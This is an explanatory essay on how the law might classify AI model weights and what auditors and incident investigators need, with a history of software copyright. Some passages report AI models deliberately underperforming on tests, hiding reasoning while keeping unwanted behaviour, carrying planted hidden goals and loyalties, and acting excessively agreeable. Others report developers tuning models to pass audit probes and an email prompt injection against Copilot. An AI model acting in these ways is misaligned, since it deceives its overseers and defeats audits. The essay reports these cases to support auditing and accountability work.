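# How the legal classification of model weights could shape safety obligations

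## What are model weights, and what does it mean for the law to classify them?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A neural network is a computer program that passes information through layers of small connected units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. A large AI model has billions of weights, and their values determine whether it can translate a contract or produces gibberish. A company whose weights file is stolen has more or less lost the model. How the law classifies that file remains unsettled almost everywhere.

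### A model with two weights

Take a spam filter with two inputs and one output. The first input is the number of exclamation marks in an email, and the second is the number of links to unfamiliar websites. The filter multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

score = (w₁ × exclamation marks) + (w₂ × links)

A score near 1 means spam and a score near 0 means ordinary mail. The training procedure sets w₁ and w₂, not the programmer. Suppose both start at 0.1, and the first training email has three exclamation marks and one link. A person has marked it as spam, so the right score is 1. The filter gives it 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. The training procedure then raises each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ goes up by 0.05 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.09, to 0.19, and w₂ goes up by 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.03, to 0.13. The same email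 now scores 0.70.

The second email, from a friend, has four exclamation marks, no links and a correct score of 0. The filter gives it 0.19 × 4 = 0.76. The procedure cuts w₁ by 0.05 × 0.76 × 4 = 0.152, to 0.038, and leaves w₂ unchanged because the email has no links. After many more passes through the two emails, w₁ approaches 0 and w₂ approaches 1.

With those two numbers, the model ignores exclamation marks and counts links, a rule that nobody wrote down. The rule is bad because a newsletter with five links would score 5. The fault lies in the choice of training emails, not in the code.

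Larger models repeat this arithmetic across many units and layers, with another simple operation between layers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule the government has since rescinded, defines a model's parameters, or weights, as "any value learned during training". Under its method for counting them, a single layer with I inputs and O outputs has I × O weights, which for the spam filter is 2 × 1 = 2. Training takes about six operations per weight per example, two to compute the output and four to correct the weights, so the filter needs 12 operations per email. For the largest models, the European Union's AI Act sets a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the export rule set one of 10²⁶.

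A model with "7 billion parameters" consists of 7 billion such numbers. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* teaching page, about half of the numbers in a typical mid-sized model are in the feed-forward layers, which process each piece of text separately, and about 38% are in the attention layers, which relate the pieces to one another. The file takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and 28 at 32 bits, and nobody can read a rule from its numbers as one can with 0 and 1.

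### What the weights are not

*Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, describes a trained model as two files. A small run file specifies the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the calculations, and a much larger file holds the weights. The run file is ordinary software. For the spam filter, it would contain the instruction to multiply, multiply and add, and the weights file would contain 0 and 1.

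Model weights can be used without the developer's code, since anyone who has them can write a new run file for the same architecture. The code alone is much less useful, because an untrained architecture produces meaningless output. The Bureau of Industry and Security described trained weights as valuable intellectual property because rivals can often find an architecture in public documents, or reconstruct it, far more easily than they can train new weights.

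The training data, which in the example is the two emails, is also separate from the weights and is not distributed with the filter, although large models memorise some of the text they train on. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in plain language, that a developer places ahead of the user's message. Changing it changes the model's behaviour without altering any weights. The finished application adds further software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the cause may be the weights, a recently edited prompt or a failed content filter, and each may have come from a different firm.

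Outsiders' access to the weights depends on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send text over the internet and receive text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the procedure in between is hidden and may involve more than one model, as well as processing before and after. A user therefore cannot be sure which weights produced an answer. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Releasing them does not reveal what the model was trained on, and, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) stresses, it does not imply that the training data, the training code or the licence meets an open-source standard. Release does change who controls the model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance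 of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers of open-weight models, unlike providers of closed ones, often lack any practical means to monitor or remedy what others do with them.

### Source code, object code and weights

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. For example, a programmer might write a spam filter containing the instruction "if there are any links, mark as spam". Few people could decipher the compiled version of that line, but a person wrote the original.

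Model weights and object code are both numbers, and equally opaque. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) distinguish them on the grounds that object code mostly derives from something a human wrote, while weights do not reflect human authorship as clearly. The Wolters Kluwer post sets out, without quite endorsing, the reply that whoever has high-level control of the training process may be the author of the weights, even if they could not have predicted or explained the resulting numbers.

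*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which is about free speech rather than copyright, places weights closer to object code because people write and read the code for training and running a model but not the weights. This conflicts with Henderson and Lemley less than it seems to, since weights differ from object code in where the numbers came from but are much like it in whether a person can read them.

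Some weights are written without training, and some can be translated into readable code, which qualifies the usual claim that no person wrote the weights and no person can read them. Tracr, a research tool from 2023, mechanically compiles human-written programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most current models. In 2026, general-purpose AI models began to write weights directly. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network of 20,486 weights that could play the computer game Breakout, with no tools and no training. The networks it produced played well. Only about 4% of the weights in such a network were nonzero, whereas ordinary training makes nearly all of them nonzero. Two AI models then translated one of these networks into readable Python code, which chose the same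 move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

A network like that has a program behind it, much as object code does, though a machine designed the program. The method is still limited. The networks Astra wrote by hand to recognise handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. When Goworek and colleagues gave Astra networks they had trained on three new games, it recovered the board layout but mostly missed how the games worked. Large commercial models come from training, so the formula still holds for them. But a court could not settle the matter from the file format alone, because two files that look the same may have different origins.

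### What a legal classification does

Classifying something in law means placing it in a category that carries certain rules. Courts do this for a particular purpose. A court may decide whether a program is a literary work in a dispute over copying, or whether it is a good when a buyer claims the warranties that come with goods. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copyright protects object code, and in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991) that software is a good under the Uniform Commercial Code. The rulings are compatible because neither case required the court to decide what software is for every purpose.

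Weights already have several legal statuses at once. In the United States, copyright protects a model's code, while the weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright or a patent and are in practice protected by trade secrecy and contract, according to the chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). European Union law has an additional right, for databases that took substantial investment to assemble, and the Wolters Kluwer post argues that a weights file could qualify. American law has no such right. If a model contains a "copy" of someone else's book in the statutory sense, then under the analysis in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), downloading its weights makes another copy. A developer could thus infringe an author's copyright by distributing weights in which it owns no copyright itself.

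How the law classifies weights has practical consequences well before any lawsuit. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and found that 61.4% carried permissive open-source licences. These are essentially copyright licences, so if copyright does not protect weights, it is unclear what permission the licences grant.

The rescinded American export rule applied to the weights themselves, for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and stopped applying once a developer had published them. California's SB 53 uses almost the same threshold but applies to the developer. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis explains that large developers above the threshold must publish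 a safety framework, including how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report to the state within 15 days any theft of weights that results in death or injury. None of these provisions depends on whether weights are software, speech or property. Trade secrecy still matters, because a developer may redact its published documents to protect its secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions, as far as secrecy allows, and keeps the full versions for five years.

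### Liability and disclosure

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm or a broken duty, usually enforced through compensation or a penalty. Disclosure is handing over information to the public, a regulator or the other side in a lawsuit because the law requires it. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which the injured person normally has to prove. Strict liability requires no such proof. It applies to copyright infringement in the United States, where Chambers notes that intent and knowledge don't affect whether an infringer is liable, though they can affect how much the infringer pays.

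Suppose the spam filter discards a hospital's message because it contains a link, and the patient misses an urgent appointment. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the developer did something a careful developer would not have done, such as training the filter on only two emails. The developer holds most of the evidence, so the claim may depend on what the developer has to disclose and whether an outside expert can examine the weights. Under strict product liability, which applies only if the filter counts as a product, the patient has to show that the filter was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

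The law could treat model weights in any of six ways. It could treat them as a work of authorship, which would give their maker a copyright, or as speech, which would limit the government's power to restrict or compel their publication. As a trade secret, they would stay out of public view for as long as the owner guarded them. As a product, they would expose the maker to strict liability. As a controlled export, they would need a licence before being sent abroad. Or the law could regulate the model as a whole and impose duties according to its size or danger, however the weights themselves are classified.

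The legal classification of model weights is unsettled in nearly every jurisdiction. The core American intellectual property statutes do not define model weights, and by mid-2026 no American decision had squarely established copyright in them. In Europe, the Wolters Kluwer post describes the run file as easy to classify and the weights as puzzling. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) similarly states that the code that trains and runs a model can be protected as a computer program, while the interpretation of the weights "remains an open question".

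## What do auditors and incident investigators need from the weights?

Suppose the patient who missed the appointment sues. Someone now has to find out why the spam filter discarded the hospital's message, and for that they need a way to test it. They also need to know that they are testing the filter that was running on the day, since the developer may have retrained it. An auditor, who examines a model independently and often before anything has gone wrong, needs much the same things. Five tests measure how far a legal classification of weights helps these people:

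- Access: can an independent examiner get far enough into the model to answer the question at hand?
- Identification: can the examiner tie a harm to one version of the model, and does that version still exist?
- Reporting: must whoever learns of a defect or an incident tell someone who can act on it?
- Responsibility: does an identifiable person or company have to answer for the harm?
- Confidentiality: can all of this happen without the weights leaking?

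The tests can conflict. Giving every litigant the weights, for example, would provide excellent access but no confidentiality. Reporting and responsibility depend mostly on legal duties, such as the 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53. Access, identification and confidentiality also depend on engineering, so a law can grant a right of inspection that nobody can use.

### What each level of access allows

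With black-box access, the examiner can only send emails to the spam filter and see whether it discards them. By trying enough emails, she can work out that links matter and exclamation marks don't. If she can also see the score, she can recover the whole model from two emails. An email with one exclamation mark and no links scores w₁, and an email with one link and no exclamation marks scores w₂.

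Seeing the score is a form of grey-box access, which gives a limited view of a model's inner workings. Nobody can recover a commercial model with two queries, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evaluator with grey-box access can work out a language model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

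White-box access gives an auditor the whole system, including the weights. She can read the activations, the numbers that pass between units while the model processes a text. She can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search automatically for inputs that make the model misbehave. She can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to check whether a few examples bring out a dangerous ability it does not normally show.

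*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor could read the spam filter's rule from its weights, 0 and 1, but would need the two training emails to see where the rule came from.

Every white-box technique in their survey also works when the auditor can run any process on the model remotely but cannot copy its parameters. The law could therefore give auditors a right to examine weights without a right to possess them.

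When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of proprietary models consisted mostly of black-box testing and limited documentation. They objected that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and that black-box testing cannot separate a model from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues were responding to Google, among others. In 2021, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

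Google's side has some merit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box tests also work on any model, whatever its internal design.

### What the audit experiments found

Later experiments support neither side fully. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and combined each way with two kinds of training against disclosure, which made 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was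 right.

With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were all black-box and used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the target. Success rates reached 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the investigator supplied the opening words of its reply. White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the harder models, they made little difference or lowered the success rate. One method, which adjusts the activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

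These figures overstate how well a real auditor would do, since an auditor could hardly submit ten accusations and get credit for one correct one. On the other hand, a stronger investigator might have got more out of the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which turned up relevant evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator, because it used them too little or could not tell the evidence from noise. The best-performing tools also need more access than a public chat window provides, so a statute that promised "black-box access" without further detail might not let auditors use even these.

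*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives one reason why some black-box audits succeed. It measured how often models with planted clinical biases openly relied on the bias in their written reasoning when they chose the biased answer. That rate had a correlation of 0.79 with black-box audit success, where 1 would be perfect. Audits that depend on this openness are fragile, because it can be trained away. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites evidence that penalising a model for undesirable reasoning can lead it to leave out the reasoning but keep the behaviour.

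The worst results for auditors come from a contest between human teams. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in some tests. The team spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, prompting the models and measuring their internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. After another 80 hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

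Fine-tuning on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes also improved the models that weren't built to underperform, so it was poor at telling the two kinds apart. Still, an auditor who can fine-tune a model is much more likely to find out what it could do in the wrong hands than one who cannot. The contest involved one team and a handful of models that other researchers had built to mislead it, so accidental underperformance may be easier to catch.

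Auditors who have a model's weights still can't fully understand them. But a legal right to examine weights becomes more valuable as the tools for doing so improve, and auditors can only use those better tools on today's models if someone has kept the weights.

### How much assurance an audit can give

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are rough.

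| Level | Length and cost | Access to the model | What the audit would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries, output probabilities, and the option of switching off safety filters | Intentional concealment; abilities that are hard to bring out |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, with samples of training logs and data | Undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
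| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and the training data | Tampered monitoring; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspection of weights, data and deployment, backed by hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Much of what AAL-2 adds has little to do with weights. The auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff and read the records of release decisions, which would reveal whether the company had published only its favourable results.

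Auditors need time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four days of full white-box access may well be less useful than a month of good black-box access.

Companies reasonably worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. An auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can manage the risk with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. Brundage and colleagues point to corporate mergers, where "clean teams" study a rival's secrets but take no part in the decisions those secrets could influence. They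 also want to prevent the company from watching the tests and training its model to pass them.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, could in principle let an auditor run tests on a model's weights without seeing them, and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. For the largest models, confidentiality still depends on contracts, locked rooms and supervised devices. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

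### Tying a harm to one version

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the slightest change to the file gives a completely different one. If a developer gives a regulator the hash of a weights file on release day, the regulator learns nothing useful about the weights but can check two years later whether the file the developer produces is the one it released. Firmware audits in software security already cite the hash of the exact file the auditors examined.

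A hash identifies a file but does not measure the model's behaviour. If someone rounds the weights to save memory, the copy has a new hash even if it answers almost every question identically. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the weights, such as the system prompt and the filters.

This second gap is serious for hosted models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that the public name of a hosted model refers to a service that the provider assembles anew for each request from weights, prompts, filters, settings and hardware. The paper calls a reference stable if the name refers to the same configuration for every observation in a given context, such as a period, a country or a group of users. A safety claim is "bound" if its reference is stable in the contexts where people rely on it. An unbound claim may be true of the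 configuration the auditor tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the one they are dealing with.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The model's name did not change, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their results still held. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators in several jurisdictions acted. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

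They also tested the best identifier that a provider supplied, a "fingerprint" that OpenAI returned with each answer to describe the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 fingerprints. None of the six returned the same fingerprint every time. The steadiest, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. GPT-4.1 returned 223. The fingerprint also reflects software and hardware, so these results are not evidence that OpenAI kept changing the weights, but they do mean that an outsider cannot use the fingerprint to prove that the weights stayed the same.

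Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" several times, record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply, and average the values for each token. They repeat this later and calculate the average difference between the two sets of averages. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they pool the readings, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. In their tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents per model at GPT-4.1's prices.

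The study monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, it found nine likely changes across 14 services, or about 2.2 a year for each service. One drawback for an investigator is that the method cannot distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new hardware. Another is that only 23% of the services the study could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned the probabilities the method needs. A provider that knew which probes to expect could also tune its model to answer them as before.

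A stronger solution needs the provider to run the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and settings that produced it. Anyone could then check which configuration gave which answer without seeing the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the key management this requires does not yet exist for AI systems at commercial scale. Until it does, they argue, auditors can either repeat their work on a fixed schedule or treat every conversation as one with an unaudited system. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically after a material change, but there is no agreement yet on which changes are material.

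### Reconstructing an incident

Even with the right weights, an investigator may fail to reproduce a harmful answer. A language model gives each candidate for the next word a raw score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one word. The probability of word i is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the word's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a medical chatbot is choosing between advising a patient to "stop" a drug, with a score of 2, and to "double" it, with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it says "double" 27% of the time. At 0.5, the figure is 12%. An investigator who had the right weights but assumed the lower temperature would underestimate the danger by more than half.

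The random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, should in theory let an investigator repeat the exact answer. But Chauvin and colleagues found that identical requests to GPT-4.1 returned slightly different probabilities. Differences between machines and the other requests a server is handling at the same time both affect the result. A reconstruction is therefore likely to show how often the harmful answer occurs, but it may never reproduce the original word for word.

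Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for incident investigators, covering the inputs and outputs of the model and every component around it. These include the system prompt, the user's messages, any web pages the model read and its written reasoning. They also want developers to record the exact model version, the temperature, the seed and any changes between versions. In severe cases, they say developers should give investigators grey-box or white-box access to that same version in the same software environment.

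Most of this list is not weights, and investigators can explain some incidents without them. Chauvin and colleagues recount that xAI deployed a modified system prompt to Grok's users on the social network X three times in 2025. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. An expert given only the weights would have missed the cause each time.

The same goes for EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. To diagnose it properly, Ezell and colleagues would ask for the logs, the model's reasoning, and documents on Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

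Logs are also the evidence most likely to disappear. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI under which the company stores nothing by default. If a harm is discovered after six months, the company may still have the weights but no record of the conversation.

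Longer retention reduces users' privacy, since the logs contain whatever users confided. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge in a copyright case against OpenAI ordered it in May 2025 to preserve all ChatGPT outputs, and that the district judge declined to reconsider the order the following month. The district judge accepted the inference that some users might want to delete their data because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that The New York Times and other news organisations have asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs.

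Retiring a model can put evidence out of reach without deleting anything. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, reported that plaintiffs in several pending lawsuits over the model accused the company of causing wrongful death. Developers could still query GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but the users in those lawsuits had talked to it through ChatGPT, which had its own system prompt and filters. An outside expert who wanted to test GPT-4o as it ran in ChatGPT would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

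Keeping old weights is much cheaper than keeping old models in service. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a low-cost first step. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first of its models to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The promise is voluntary, guarantees nothing if the company fails, and does not mention the system prompts or logs that an investigator would need alongside the weights.

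Open-weight models are easy to preserve, because anyone can keep a copy and compute its hash, but it is harder to trace where they came from. Chae and colleagues found that in model cards, the descriptive pages published with models, developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other models shaped theirs, for example by generating the training data. A hash can prove that two files are identical but not that one model descends from another. If a modified copy harms someone, an investigator may be able to identify the file exactly and still not know whose training caused the defect.

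## How did software become a literary work, and what did that change?

Investigators of ordinary software often hold a file they cannot read, because most makers sell the object code and keep the source code private. Copyright law helped make that a safe way to do business, although in the 1970s it was unclear whether copyright covered programs at all.

### The commission and its dissenters

When Congress rewrote the American copyright statute in 1976, it could not decide how to treat computers, so it froze the law on computer uses as it stood at the end of 1977 and waited for advice from the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which it had set up in 1974. The commission heard more than 100 witnesses and issued its final report on 31 July 1978. It recommended that Congress state explicitly that copyright covers programs "to the extent that they embody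 an author's original creation", lift the freeze, and let anyone in rightful possession of a copy use and adapt it. Its reasoning was largely economic. Programs cost a great deal to write and almost nothing to duplicate, so the commission thought makers would distribute them widely only if the law stopped others from copying them.

In the *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey*, the novelist John Hersey called copyright "inappropriate, as well as unnecessary" for programs in the form that runs a computer. He argued that authors make books and maps for people to read, whereas a finished program is addressed to a machine and does mechanical work. He accepted copyright in the flow charts and drafts that programmers read. His objection applies more strongly to model weights, which usually have no human-written original.

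Rhoda Karpatkin, another commissioner, also dissented. She noted in CONTU's report that Melville Nimmer, a leading copyright scholar, shared some of Hersey's doubts. Nimmer voted with the majority but suggested that Congress could later limit protection to programs that themselves produce copyrightable works. That limit would protect a program that generated a video game's pictures but not one that ran a building's air conditioning.

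Congress sided with the majority. In *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives*, the commission's former executive director said the bill embodied its recommendations on programs. The statute, passed in December 1980, defined a program as a set of "statements or instructions to be used directly or indirectly in a ...". The commission wanted to let any "rightful possessor" of a copy run the program, but Congress gave that right to the "owner" of a copy, a change that later mattered a good deal.

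### From readable text to object code

Courts still had to decide whether copyright covered the object code in a chip. The doubt went back to 1908, when the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of a tune because people could not read the music from it. In 1979, a federal judge reasoned in much the same way about a hand-held chess computer. A rival had duplicated the program in the computer's memory chip, and the judge ruled under the older copyright law that a copy had to be in a form people could see and read.

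The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected that approach in 1982, in a case about a copied video game. Digital Law Online, a treatise on software law, quotes the court as refusing to allow "an unlimited loophole" for people who duplicated a program on a silicon chip but not its written text.

Apple's case against Franklin Computer came to the same court a year later. Franklin sold a clone of the Apple II and had copied Apple's programs to make it. Apple sued over 14 of them, but the trial judge refused to order Franklin to stop while the case went on. Judge Dolores Sloviter (1983) reversed that refusal in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation*.

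Franklin argued that object code could not be a literary work because people do not read it. Sloviter answered that the 1976 Act protects works that people need a machine to perceive. She added that the 1980 definition covers instructions a computer uses "directly", which describes object code. Franklin also argued that an operating system, the software that manages a computer and its other programs, is a method of operation, which copyright never protects. Sloviter reasoned that Apple was claiming the instructions, not the method. If a rival could write a different program to do the same job, Apple's program was one expression of an idea, and copyright could protect it.

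The ruling covered every kind of program in every form. Nussbaum (1984), in *Software Protection*, credited it with helping to stabilise the law on software. Oddly, a company could now sell millions of copies of a literary work that, unlike a novel, no buyer could read, and stop all of them from copying it.

### Europe, TRIPS and the right to study a program

The European Community's software directive of 1991 required member states to protect programs as literary works. Article 10 of TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization, extended the same duty to most of the world from 1995 and covers programs "whether in source or object code".

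The directive also lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works to find the ideas behind it, a right that would interest an auditor. A contract term that forbids this is void. Users may also decompile a program, translating its object code back into something like source code, if they must do so to make other software work with it. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, though the contract may regulate how.

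American law gives users weaker rights to reverse engineer software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a court of appeals allowed a games company to decompile Sega's object code as fair use, because the company had no other way to learn how to make compatible games. But in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another court enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering. American software makers can therefore often use contracts to ban reverse engineering that copyright law would allow.

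The European right to study software also has a gap, since it belongs to people who are entitled to use a copy. It would probably help someone who studies a spam filter installed on her own computer, but a person who sends text to a hosted model has no copy to study.

### What owners could keep back

A patent applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and patent offices normally publish the application 18 months after filing. Copyright, by contrast, protects a work as soon as someone records it, even if nobody else ever sees it. In the United States, protection lasts 95 years from publication for a program that a company's employees write.

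American owners must register a work before they can sue over it, and registration requires a deposit with the Copyright Office. The public may inspect deposits, which alarmed software makers, so the Office normally requires only the first 25 and last 25 pages of a long program's source code. A program of 100,000 lines, printed at 50 lines a page, fills 2,000 pages, so the deposit is 2.5% of it.

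An applicant whose code contains trade secrets can disclose even less. She may black out the secret parts of those 50 pages, as long as more is visible than blacked out and the visible part shows an appreciable amount of original code. She may instead file only the first and last ten pages with nothing blacked out, which is 1% of the example, or file mostly object code with at least ten consecutive pages of source code.

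This rule made sense for identifying a work in an ownership dispute, but it is almost useless to an accident investigator. The deposit will rarely contain the faulty lines, and an owner who registers one version does not have to register the next. A fully published patent would not help either. A patent on the spam filter would explain the idea of counting links, but an investigator needs to know which version was running when the hospital's message disappeared.

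Copyright left software owners free to choose whether to publish their source code. Open-source developers publish theirs and use copyright to set conditions on its reuse. Owners who sold programs commercially mostly shipped object code and relied on trade secrecy to protect what they held back.

### No duty of quality, and a cap on damages

Copyright sets no standard of quality, so a program that miscalculates every invoice gets the same protection as one that calculates them correctly. Copyright affected liability through the software licence.

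Running a program means copying it into the computer's memory, and copying needs the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies. An exception added in 1980 covers only the owner of a copy, so software makers said they licensed copies rather than sold them. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), a federal court of appeals accepted that customers who had licensed their software were not owners and could not use the exception. Customers therefore needed the licence to run the program, and the maker could add whatever other terms it liked to that licence.

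In 1993, the construction contractor M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare its bid for a hospital project in Seattle. The bid was $70 million, according to ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*. The program repeatedly displayed an error message on the day of the bid, but Mortenson submitted its figure anyway and won the contract. It then discovered that the bid was $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a newer version to some of the customers who ran into it, but not to Mortenson.

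Mortenson sued for breach of warranty. The licence, which came with the disks and in the manuals, capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee and excluded lost profits and other consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a defect rather than the price of the defective product. Mortenson replied that its contract was the purchase order, which contained no such limits, and that it had never seen the licence terms.

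Justice Johnson (2000), in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation*, held for the majority that the terms were part of the contract and that Mortenson had accepted them by using the program. He relied partly on the software trade's common practice of contracting this way. He also held that the licence's limit on damages was not unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Mortenson therefore could not recover its $1.95 million and was entitled to no more than a refund of the licence fee.

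The dissent at the Supreme Court of Washington rejected the majority's theory of "layered contracting", in which a deal takes shape in stages. It argued that the parties had a binding contract before the software arrived, so the licence was only a proposal to change it. The dissent would have sent the case back for a trial court to decide whether Mortenson had agreed to the change. The dissent's reading seems better for an ordinary purchase, but software sellers have been able to rely on the majority's rule.

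Copyright gave software makers a reason to require a licence, and so a routine opportunity to impose these terms. It was only partly responsible for them, because sellers of ordinary goods in the United States may also disclaim warranties and exclude consequential damages. The court in *Mortenson* decided the case under the law on sales of goods.

The cap has limits too. Under the same sales law, a clause that excludes damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable. A licence also binds only those who agree to it. If an email provider licensed the spam filter on Timberline's terms, it might recover only its fee. The patient who missed an appointment had not agreed to those terms and could still sue the developer.

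Many open-weight models continue this practice by using permissive licences such as MIT and Apache, which disclaim warranties and exclude liability for damages. If copyright does not cover weights, downloaders may not need the licence's permission and would have less reason to accept its terms, so the disclaimers may not bind them.

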